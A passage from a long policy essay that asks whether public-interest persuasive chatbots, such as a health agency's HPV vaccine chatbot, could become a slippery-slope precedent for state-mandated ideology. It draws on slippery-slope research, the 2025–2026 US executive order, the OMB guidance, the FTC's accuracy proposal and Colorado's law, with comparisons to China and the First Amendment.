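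Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists critical of Thaler and Sunstein, think that vague boundaries encourage slippery slopes. In *Little Brother Is Watching You* (2009), they distinguish two kinds of vagueness. Some boundaries, such as the age at which a child becomes an adult, lie on a measurable scale. Others depend on similarity. A butter knife resembles a steak knife, which resembles a dagger, which resembles a sword, and a sword is perhaps a little like a gun. Because similarity has no such scale, even an arbitrary limit is hard to set.

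Beliefs about health have the second kind of vagueness. "The HPV vaccine is safe" is close to "the national vaccination schedule is sensible", which is close to "the health ministry has handled vaccines well". That in turn is close to "the government deserves your trust". An official could move from the first belief to the last without seeming to change the subject.

Rizzo and Whitman accept that people can defend a vague boundary. Most countries treat 18-year-olds as adults even though nothing special happens on that birthday. Vagueness also doesn't determine which way policy moves, and could in principle lead to less government interference. A parliament could restrict a health agency's chatbot to vaccines that the medicines regulator has licensed. The list would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone could see when the agency had gone beyond it.

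A sharper line than the one around health is whether the government penalizes providers for disagreeing with it. The subject of a chatbot's persuasion can shift gradually, but a provider either faces a penalty or does not. Suppose the second premise is right, and official chatbots spread from vaccines to pandemic policy and then to national history. The result could be a lot of government propaganda, but there would be no state mandate as long as other chatbots remained free to contradict it. To reach the conclusion, a supporter of the precedent argument also has to explain how governments would come to penalize disagreement.

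One way vaccine chatbots could become a precedent for mandated ideology is if people stop seeing the difference between influence and compulsion as important. Rizzo and Whitman complain that Sunstein and Thaler treat freedom of choice as a matter of degree, measured by how burdensome it is for people to go their own way. On this view, even a law requiring motorcycle helmets leaves riders a choice, since they can ride without one and pay the fine. Similarly, if all chatbots carry somebody's values and persuade to some extent, a mandate may look like a stronger version of what already happens. It is probably true that no chatbot is neutral, but people who use this to defend vaccine chatbots should be careful not to erase the difference between influence and compulsion.

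Psychologists have tested how boundaries shift when people get new examples. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, told students about an invented dispute in Finland over which places should get protection for their natural beauty. A place qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. Some of the students decided whether to protect a place with 179 species. Of the 15 who had read that a place with 194 species already qualified, 11 wanted to protect the new one, compared with none of the 15 whose example had 218 species.

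Other students rated the argument that protecting the example would lead to protecting the place with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the example had 194 species, with an average rating of 4 compared with 2.6. Their ratings therefore matched how other students had actually moved the boundary. Later experiments in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) found that slippery slope arguments are stronger when the two ends of the slope are more alike.

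If people judge belief targets in the same way, accepting one for the HPV vaccine would make targets for other vaccines seem normal, and accepting those might do the same for pandemic advice. A jump from vaccines to the merits of a ruling party is much less plausible because the two have little in common, so the cases in between would deserve the most attention. But the Finnish experiment used small groups of students, a simple numerical scale and a subject nobody felt strongly about. In politics, opponents would point out the differences at every step.

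Finding a slippery slope convincing is also poor evidence that it exists. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) reports 15 studies of who accepts these arguments, mostly using everyday examples such as a dieter whose one cookie leads to regaining 15 pounds. Conservatives consistently rated the arguments as more logical than liberals did, apparently because they relied more on intuition. The paper also cites earlier work that linked slippery-slope thinking to conspiratorial thinking and low trust in other people. The people health agencies most hope to reach with a debunking chatbot may therefore be especially likely to see it as the start of something worse.

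### Whether governments would use the concession

In The Dish's *Slippery Slopes That Don't Exist* (2011), the law professor Andrew Koppelman summarizes Schauer as arguing that a merely possible danger should carry no weight. Koppelman's example is the American government's power to tax incomes, which would in theory let it take 100% of them. Nobody worries about this because no government has a reason to wreck its own economy.

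Governments do have reasons to influence what citizens believe about them, so the third premise can't be dismissed in this way. A second example in The Dish poses a bigger problem for the premise. The health economist Austin Frakt observes that the lack of a legal precedent is not what stops the American government from making people eat broccoli. It may not be what stops governments from mandating ideology in chatbots either. Voters, courts, opposition parties and the companies themselves would all resist a mandate, even after a health agency had launched a vaccine chatbot.

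Rizzo and Whitman argue that a society able to refuse a mandate today may not be able to refuse one later, because different people will be making the decision. The officials who launch a vaccine chatbot may sincerely intend to stop there, but they cannot bind the ministers who replace them. This is a good reason to write limits into law instead of relying on officials' intentions.

Another objection is that Chinese regulators extended older controls on websites and recommendation feeds to chatbots, so their mandate is not evidence that public-interest persuasion leads to compulsory ideology. Defenders of the precedent argument can answer that they are worried about democracies. A government that does not need its citizens' consent has little use for precedents, but an elected one has to persuade voters and judges, who pay attention to what they have accepted before.

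This is a fair answer, but the argument loses its best-known example. China's rules show how bad the danger case could be, but they are little evidence of how likely it is in a country with free elections. Supporting the causal reading would require finding a democracy where acceptance of voluntary health persuasion helped a government control what private chatbots say about politics, and didn't just come before that control.

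The Chinese case may also suggest that if democracies follow a similar path, the precedent is more likely to be their existing laws on online speech than a vaccine chatbot.

### How one step could make the next easier

Volokh's main contribution is to replace the image of a slippery slope with specific mechanisms that people can check one at a time. Several of these mechanisms could apply to chatbots.

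**Lower costs.** Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want simple cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of the people in each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for face recognition would at first get only 42% of the vote, while simple cameras would get 56%, because people who want face recognition would support them too. Once the cameras are installed and paid for, adding face recognition costs nothing extra in this example, so it wins with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The people who wanted only simple cameras helped bring about the result they most disliked.

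A vaccine chatbot would save a future censor very little work, because a system prompt is easy to write. Most of the work in a mandate goes into inspectors, test questions, filings and penalties. A voluntary chatbot requires none of these, but a law obliging all providers to give accurate vaccine information would. Rizzo and Whitman note that a tax of $1.25 costs little more to collect than a tax of $1, while the first dollar requires a system of collection. Likewise, a regulator that already tested every chatbot on vaccines could easily add questions about the government's record.

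**Changed attitudes.** Busy people often assume that if something is legal, somebody competent has decided it is reasonable. Volokh expects this to happen most when an issue is complicated, people have no firm views on it, and they trust the legal system. The rules for chatbots are complicated, and probably few people have firm views about them yet.

People also tend to forget the conditions attached to a decision. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to obtain a list of the phone numbers a person had dialled. One of its reasons was that callers knew phone companies recorded those numbers for billing and other purposes. When Congress debated the tracking of internet use in 2001, both sides treated the decision as a guide, but this reason was no longer part of the discussion. Voters might similarly remember that the government uses chatbots to correct false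 beliefs, but forget that the practice began with one vaccine and strong evidence.

A university experiment is unlikely to change attitudes in this way, since it has no legal authority. A ministry's chatbot might, and a statute probably would. But where few people trust the government, an official chatbot could make the public more suspicious of the next one.

**Small steps.** Rizzo and Whitman use smoking rules on American aircraft to show how modest rules can add up. Regulators required separate sections for smokers in 1973, banned smoking on domestic flights of under two hours in 1988, and extended the ban to all scheduled domestic flights in 1990 and to international ones in 2000. Each rule, they argue, made the next one look like a reasonable compromise. They support this with an experiment in which shoppers split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the researchers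 added an expensive camera, the mid-priced one became more than twice as popular as the cheap one.

The smoking rules are weaker evidence of a slippery slope than they seem, because a series of stricter rules may also result from people learning more. Growing knowledge about the harm of second-hand smoke could explain every step, and many passengers are glad of the result.

But small changes to a chatbot are easier to miss than changes to airline rules, because an agency can alter a system prompt overnight without telling anyone. It could extend a chatbot's instructions from the HPV vaccine to all childhood vaccines, then to pandemic rules, and then to complaints about how the ministry handled the pandemic. None of these changes would make much of a news story, and Volokh observes that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series.

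**Demands for equal treatment.** Some people oppose a policy but would rather it covered everyone than only some. Volokh's example is a state that considers paying for pupils to attend private schools. In his hypothetical vote, a plan that includes religious schools gets 50%, short of the 55% it needs, while a plan for secular schools alone gets 60%. Once the secular plan is in force, a proposal to add religious schools also gets 60%, because some people who opposed funding any private schools think it is unfair to exclude religious ones.

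If a health ministry had a persuasive chatbot, the education ministry might want one for national history, and religious groups might ask for public money to build one about marriage. If a law protected vaccine facts in every chatbot, people would ask why it did not also protect facts about crime or the economy. Each group could present its demand as a request for fairness. But the same sense of unfairness could also lead people to reject all official targets for what the public should believe, so appeals to fairness do not always favour the censor.

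**Pressure to enforce.** This mechanism applies only to laws. If providers evaded a law on how chatbots answer vaccine questions, some legislators who had never liked it might still vote for stricter monitoring, because they think a widely ignored law is worse.

A health mandate therefore looks like a much more dangerous first step than a voluntary health chatbot. The mandate creates the machinery, carries the authority of law and brings enforcement problems. The main risks with the voluntary chatbot are that its purpose will change unnoticed and that other groups will demand chatbots of their own.

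Volokh also observes that a constitutional right that rules out the danger case can make the instant case safer to accept, because voters no longer have to fear that one will lead to the other. This protection depends on courts continuing to uphold the right. When introducing a later version of the article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that confiscating people's guns was unconstitutional, but that the vote was five to four and a future court might overrule the decision.

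### Two calculations

Suppose that the route from an accepted vaccine chatbot to a state mandate has five steps. Other agencies launch persuasive chatbots. Some of these take up political subjects. Parliament requires private chatbots to repeat official health advice, then extends the requirement to politics, and finally the courts uphold it. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

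0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

Each step is likely, but they probably won't all happen. People who hear a detailed account can easily miss this, because each part sounds plausible. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance instead, the chance of all five is about 59%, so a long chain can still be likely. A single unlikely step lowers the total sharply. If the first four steps each had a 90% chance, but the country's courts had only a 10% chance of upholding a political mandate at the last step, the total would be less than 7%.

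None of these results shows how accepting the vaccine chatbot would affect the chance of a mandate, because a government might impose one in another way, such as by building on laws on online speech or by acting during a war. Estimating that effect requires comparing the chance of a mandate if people accept such chatbots with the chance if they refuse them.

In another invented example, the chance of a mandate over the next 20 years is 12% if people accept public-interest belief targets and 10% if they refuse. If a mandate would do 100 units of harm, those two extra percentage points add 2 units of expected harm, so the chatbots are worth having if they do more than 2 units of good. Someone who blamed them for the whole 12% would require more than 12.

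An increase of two points could still be too much. Corner and colleagues base their account of slippery slopes on decision theory, in which a small chance of a disaster can be a good reason not to act. In their study, 60 students found arguments about subjects such as euthanasia and identity cards more convincing when the feared outcome was worse, and also when it was more probable. A nationwide ideological mandate would be very bad. Even a slight extra risk of one would be hard to justify for a chatbot that adds no benefit, and the HPV chatbot did no better than official health pages.

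Nobody has measured the two chances, and the difference between them could even be negative. If a well-run vaccine chatbot taught people to expect clear limits on official persuasion, they might notice sooner when a later government ignored those limits. People who disagree about the precedent argument mostly disagree about the size of this difference, and describing in more detail how bad a mandate would be doesn't help settle that.

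### What happens if health agencies refuse

Some people reverse the precedent argument. They say that if universities and health agencies refuse to set belief targets, they will leave persuasion to governments and companies with worse targets. On this view, refusing is also a choice, and it could be more dangerous than accepting.

Sunstein and Thaler made a similar case about other kinds of influence. A cafeteria has to put either the fruit or the cake first, and whichever comes first will sell better, so they considered some paternalism inevitable and urged people to discuss which kind to have. Rizzo and Whitman disagree, arguing that a default can follow custom without anyone trying to improve other people's choices. They also warn that officials who ask only what form of paternalism to adopt will keep finding new uses for it.

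Chatbot makers can't avoid all value judgements, but they can avoid instructing a chatbot to persuade. A chatbot without that instruction would still give parents accurate answers about the HPV vaccine, so the supposed gap may be small for people who already ask such questions.

The case for public-interest persuasion is stronger where others are already persuading people of falsehoods. Even if a health agency did not use a persuasive chatbot, someone else could still build one that promotes conspiracy theories. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a second chatbot reversed the effect of a chatbot that did this. Outside an experiment, though, the people who most need a correction may never open the agency's chatbot, or may not trust it.

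Refusal could also lead to a mandate. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure sometimes makes a drastic one more likely, because the public becomes angry that nothing has been done. For example, if measles broke out after years of false claims about vaccines, in a country whose health agencies had decided against using chatbots, parliament might order every provider to give the official advice. But refusal would have caused that mandate only if voluntary chatbots could have prevented the outbreak, or at least satisfied the demand for action. The HPV trial, which found no increase in reported vaccinations, gives little reason to think they could have.

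## American rules on truthful and neutral chatbots

The United States is a good place to test the precedent argument because it has elections and independent courts, and since 2025 its federal government has tried to control political bias in chatbots. The government's stated aims are truth, neutrality and consumer protection, which few people oppose in themselves.

### An order about what the government buys

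The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the "ideological neutrality" principle, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

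Although most of this wording could apply to any ideology, the order's explanation concentrates on DEI, which it describes as among the most "pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that distort AI. It counts critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts involved. All three of its examples concern race or gender. One model changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, although it did so for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

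The Viking pictures were inaccurate, but systemic racism is a harder case because whether a particular bank or police force treats racial groups differently is partly a question of evidence. A model that followed the truth-seeking principle might therefore have to report findings that support a concept the order treats as part of a dogma.

The order applies only to federal purchasing. It advises federal officials to be "hesitant" about regulating how models sold on the private market work, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can comply by showing the agency a model's system prompt, specifications or test results to disclose its ideological judgements. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

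If a federal health agency bought a chatbot with instructions to persuade parents to vaccinate, the chatbot would have to be truthful and admit uncertainty. The order does not define an ideological judgement, so officials would have to decide whether a preference for vaccination is one. If they decided it was, making the instructions visible to parents could satisfy the rule about building such judgements into a model. But the rule against manipulating answers in favour of dogmas has no exception for disclosure, so an administration that regarded vaccination campaigns as dogma might still object.

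### From the order to contracts

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. This guidance, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency buys, for any use. It does not bind national security systems, but agencies are encouraged to follow it for those systems where practicable. It also exempts models that agencies get under free open-source licences, and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration.

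Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests. Vought suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, a form of paired-prompt audit. Agencies may also ask how a vendor has changed a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include foreign governments such as China's and state governments such as Colorado's. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

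Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory across the department in a letter that May. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a draft of a standard contract clause in March 2026 and a much narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two. The June draft keeps the duty of neutrality but no longer mentions DEI. It applies only where a model processes government data, and it exempts models built into common products such as word processors. A vendor would have to pay for a model's removal only if it failed to fix the problem after written notice, and the government would have to explain its decision.

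Neither the order nor the guidance specifies how neutral a model must be or sets a pass mark like the ones in the Chinese standard. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners worry instead that the contract clause's undefined standard, applied with the government's own benchmarks, would let officials punish companies for political reasons. Both criticisms could be right, because a vague rule with little checking may make no difference to most vendors but still let an administration punish one it dislikes.

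The purchasing rules could also affect chatbots that the government does not buy. Maintaining separate versions of a model costs money, so a developer that wants federal contracts might make the same changes for everyone. Other companies could ignore the rules and sell to the public, as the order intends.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

The administration soon intervened in the private market. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The deadline was 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC missed it by more than three months and released a proposed policy statement on 1 July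 2026, after a 2-0 vote.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the agency normally has to show that a company's statement, omission or conduct was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. A simple example is a company falsely claiming that its herbal pill cures diabetes. The proposal extends this reasoning from what a company says about its product to the answers the product gives.

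The FTC says AI companies have told consumers "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems try to give the best answer they can within the limits of the technology. People now rely on those answers for schoolwork, health, money and relationships. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that people accept answers without checking them further more than 90% of the time. The FTC concludes that a reasonable consumer expects accuracy unless the company makes clear that the system has other aims.

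A company may therefore be deceiving people if it deliberately steers answers towards a goal that they did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions", in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists others, such as building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The company's motive is no defence, whether it is following its own convictions, responding to public pressure or obeying a state law.

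Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, but a company could break the law by misleading people about how often its models hallucinate.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims, but only if the disclosure changes what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicted, would probably not be enough. A more surprising aim requires a more prominent and persistent disclosure. The FTC offers little guidance on what wording would satisfy it.

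The public could comment until 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would not have the force of law. It would explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, but the agency would still have to bring cases and persuade courts to accept its reading. A company that can't afford a long investigation may change its model before any court considers the matter.

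### A vaccine chatbot under the FTC's theory

The proposal concerns companies that market AI, so suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot for questions about children's health. The chain advertises clear and accurate answers but uses a hidden system prompt to instruct the chatbot to persuade every parent to accept the HPV vaccine. A mother asks for the arguments on both sides, and the chatbot gives her an accurate but selective account meant to persuade her.

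Under the FTC's theory, this looks deceptive. She asked for a balanced summary of a subject that is clearly important to her, and the chatbot pursued another goal that the company had not told her about. It would not matter that the pharmacy meant well or that every sentence was true. If the chatbot described itself as neutral, as the screen shown to parents in the HPV trial described the AI, the FTC might not need its new theory, because the company would have made an ordinary false claim about its product.

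The pharmacy's one good reply would be that the proposal concerns the suppression of accuracy, and a chatbot that leads people to a well-supported belief arguably suppresses nothing. This reply works best if the chatbot mentions the known side effects and answers questions about them fully. It fails if the chatbot hides a rare reaction to avoid alarming parents. In cases between these two, a court would have to decide whether people who ask for information and receive one-sided advocacy have been misled, even if they end up with a true belief.

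Now suppose the chatbot opens with "This service encourages HPV vaccination and is run by a company that sells vaccines", and keeps a short version of that notice on the screen. Parents would know what to expect, so the same conversation would probably be lawful as long as its claims were accurate. The company's advertisements also could not promise impartial advice.

The FTC's example of an adequate notice states that a system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and otherwise expect. The pharmacy would not want to say this because it believes that recommending the vaccine is the accurate answer. It could honestly disclose its goal, but the FTC might want it to admit to a bias that it denies having.

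The theory therefore deals with concealment much better than with the choice of belief. A hidden target is suspect even if it serves the public, but disclosure makes it acceptable, whoever picked it. The FTC would still have to decide which answers count as distorted. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that defend free expression online, warn that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of vaccine safety, climate science or American history. For example, officials who distrusted vaccines could treat the standard medical answer as ideological.

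### Colorado's law, seen from both sides

The FTC's theory conflicts most directly with a Colorado law. The state's original Artificial Intelligence Act gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could lead to a *disparate impact* (worse results for one group than another, even if unintended). A company could be responsible for a disparate impact caused by a customer's foreseeable use of its system. Colorado had already repealed that version when the FTC acted (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Its replacement, S.B. 26-189, takes effect in January 2027 (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026).

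Colorado's legislators presented their rules as protection against discrimination. When the FTC (2026) announced its proposal, it said the state's act appeared to "coerce companies" into changing their models' output to advance "the state's ideological objectives". The agency has similar concerns about the revised law, because AI companies might still be liable for discrimination their customers cause. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, in the agency's view, even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses may breach Section 5.

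In a hypothetical case, a landlord asks an AI system which applicants are likely to miss their rent. The developer notices that the system gives Black applicants lower scores, largely because it relies on criminal records. To reduce its legal risk in Colorado, the developer makes the system rely on those records less. Colorado would say that the developer had prevented discrimination, but the FTC could say that the landlord had asked for the best prediction and received one adjusted for a purpose nobody had mentioned.

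Who is right depends partly on how accurate the records are. If many of them belong to the wrong people, relying on them less makes the scores more accurate. The FTC itself took action against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool had wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, gives a similar example from hiring, in which LinkedIn's recommendation system favoured men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting such a system brings it closer to what an employer wants. NCLC, a centre that represents low-income consumers, also disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes AI less accurate in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

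But if the records are correct and predict missed rent, the change gives up some accuracy for fairness. Colorado may have good reasons to accept this, since minorities could otherwise be shut out of decent housing, but it is a value judgement even if the state calls it anti-discrimination. Critics who call it ideology have not thereby shown that it is wrong.

The ACLU distinguishes between what a system says and what people use it to do. Refusing someone a flat because of race is illegal whether a landlord or a machine makes the decision, so states may regulate tenant scores as they regulate other business conduct. An essay that a chatbot writes about housing discrimination is speech, and the ACLU wants the government to stay out of it. On this view, Colorado's law is not much like a state mandate because it mostly regulates decisions, not opinions. A law that forbade chatbots to discuss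 crime rates among different groups would be much more like a mandate.

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that conflict with it. A federal law normally does this if companies can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC summarises its position by saying that steering which deceives consumers remains unlawful even when a company does it to comply with a state law.

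The FTC's own exception for disclosure weakens this argument. The developer in the example could obey both Colorado and the FTC by reducing the weight of criminal records, as Colorado might want, and telling landlords that it has done so, as the FTC wants. Obeying both would be impossible only if Colorado forbade the disclosure, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC has not identified any state law that requires deception. The FTC might answer, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that such laws push companies into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That may be true, but the FTC would need evidence about particular laws, and a court would have to agree.

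### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Missouri had already tried to use consumer law against chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after several chatbots ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the companies might be breaking the state's law on deceptive business practices by presenting such answers as neutral fact, and he demanded internal documents about how they shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

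People can check what each president said and did about antisemitism. But no evidence determines how much weight to give a speech relative to a foreign policy decision, so there is no single correct ranking. Bailey, an official of the president's own party, could reasonably have complained that a chatbot should not state a contested judgement as fact. His letters instead objected only to a ranking that put the sitting president last.

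A letter is not a penalty, and a company could fight any case in court. But answering such demands is expensive, and the cheapest way to avoid them is to make the chatbot refuse the question or treat the president more kindly. Chinese companies have a similar incentive, though they risk far more. If the FTC's theory prevailed, an American company could also be accused of deception for making its chatbot avoid the subject without telling users.

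### Supporters and critics

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its proposal, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, one of Trump's senior advisers, asked the FTC to adopt the policy in full. It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to put progressive values first while presenting the models as objective, and that consumers would not expect this from models advertised as useful and reliable.

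Part of this case is strong, because developers do make value judgements, as OpenAI admits, and users usually can't see the instructions behind an answer. If a company promises impartiality while secretly training its model to favour one party, its customers have a fair complaint. Sayyed (2026) makes some criticisms but agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, and points to earlier FTC cases over false claims about AI, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

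Critics respond that the cases against DoNotPay and others concerned companies' claims about what their products could do, which the FTC could test without deciding what a chatbot ought to say about history. Three scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by CyberScoop, think the proposal confuses ideological bias with deceptive marketing, and call it absurd to judge a chatbot's answers like the medical claims for a dietary supplement. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, complains that the proposal gives companies little practical guidance and extends beyond marketing to speech with the strongest constitutional protection.

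The critics also doubt that consumers have been deceived. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey, complaint data or study of what consumers understand. They add that the FTC's own footnotes show companies advertising different qualities. Grok's maker sells it as a truth-seeking companion with unfiltered answers, while Anthropic describes Claude as safe, accurate and secure, and people may choose between them on that basis. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer doubt that the FTC could prove deception when most language models already carry disclosures about their answers.

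This argument is less convincing for hidden political instructions. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not disclose that the chatbot's maker wants users to oppose a tax. But the argument still suggests that the FTC should prove what users of a particular product believed, instead of assuming that everyone expects the same thing.

Supporters and critics agree that people make choices throughout a model's development. America First Legal concludes from this that the FTC should stop companies from hiding political choices behind a claim of neutrality. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF conclude that there is no unaltered model the FTC could order a company to return to, because a model is of little use before post-training. Both conclusions can be partly true. Without a neutral starting point, it is hard for a government to order neutrality, but a company can still tell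 users about deliberate political instructions.

The three groups would accept some legal disclosure duties, perhaps covering a model's training sources or existing system prompt, but they object to making a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, summarise the main complaint as the government installing itself as "the arbiter of truth".

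Others object that the FTC chose its examples selectively. CyberScoop found that more than half a dozen of the proposal's footnotes mention Anthropic, which has quarrelled with the administration, often as an example of bias. The proposal mentions Grok only when quoting its advertising and does not discuss Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot. A neutral rule against hidden steering would apply to Musk's changes at least as clearly as to Anthropic's published principles. Leah Siskind, who worked on AI at the Department of Homeland Security, told CyberScoop that the proposal also ignores the propaganda models absorb from authoritarian governments through their training data.

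Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler, members of Congress from opposite parties, took a middle position. They agreed that companies must not falsify facts for the sake of fairness, but wanted the FTC to protect work that prevents discrimination. The most common worry across the political spectrum was that if this administration can decide which answers are ideological distortions, later ones with different politics can do the same.

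The FTC has overreached before in pursuit of a public-interest aim. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes, but political opposition stopped it. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that the *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "national nanny" and Congress cut back its powers.

### How far this resembles China

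The American measures differ from China's on each of the points that matter most to a provider.

| | China's 2023 Measures | The American order on purchasing | The FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every provider serving the public in mainland China | Companies whose models federal agencies buy | Companies that market AI systems |
| What is banned | Content against core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the socialist system | Untruthful answers, and ideological judgements that users have not asked for and can't readily see | Deliberate steering that users would not expect and the company has not properly disclosed |
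| Who judges | The provider's own tests, then government regulators | The agency buying the model, largely from the vendor's documents | The FTC, and then the courts if a company resists |
| The penalty | Correction orders, and suspension or blocking of the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model | Investigation, a lawsuit and an order to change the practice |

The American and Chinese rules also differ on disclosure. Under the FTC's proposal, an American company could sell a socialist chatbot, a Christian one or one devoted to DEI if it were clear enough about the chatbot's aims. A Chinese company can't avoid Article 4 by disclosing that its chatbot opposes the Communist Party. Neither American measure is a state mandate in the full sense, because the order sets terms for the government's own purchases and the FTC's proposal would regulate secrecy as well as content.

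Both countries give officials the power to interpret vague standards. "Ideological dogmas" could cover almost as much as harm to the nation's image, and companies in either country may be overly cautious when they can't tell what is allowed. But an American company can challenge the government's interpretation before an independent judge and publish its objections without losing its right to operate. Hundreds of people and organisations, including some of the administration's usual allies, criticised the FTC's proposal.

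The American case gives the precedent argument mixed support. In July 2025 the White House wanted to be hesitant about regulating private models, but within a year the FTC had proposed to treat some of their ideological aims as deception. People fear this kind of expansion, from a limited rule with an attractive purpose to a much broader one. But the first step was already about ideology, so health persuasion did not turn into political control here. The White House's order and the budget office's guidance never mention public-interest chatbots, and the FTC relied on a long-standing consumer law. As in China, officials' existing powers were a more useful precedent than public-interest chatbots.

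The government also retreated in places. The budget office's guidance and the draft contract clause no longer refer to DEI, and companies gained a right to notice and a chance to correct problems. The order still names DEI, so these changes may reflect better drafting more than a change of aim. But they show that one step did not automatically lead to a stricter one.

The policy's effect now depends largely on whether the FTC keeps the exception for disclosure and makes it usable. If companies could write a simple notice in their own words, the policy would mainly prevent hidden persuasion, including by vaccine chatbots. If the FTC required companies to admit in the notice that they had distorted answers, they could safely offer only the answers that the FTC considered accurate.

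## What free-speech law lets a government say and what it may require

If a law required a company to describe its chatbot's answers as distorted, the company could challenge it in an American court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and judges have long applied it to laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. The amendment places very few limits on what the government says for itself. This is the main legal difference between a health ministry's vaccine chatbot, which gives the government's own message, and a state mandate, which controls what others say.

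### The government's own speech

Officials can take sides when the state speaks in its own name, which lawyers call *government speech*. A health department may put up posters against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal space. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Utah city could keep a donated Ten Commandments monument in a park and refuse one from another religious group, because the permanent monuments there were the city's own speech. By the same reasoning, a health ministry may run a chatbot that argues for HPV vaccination without offering another that argues against it.

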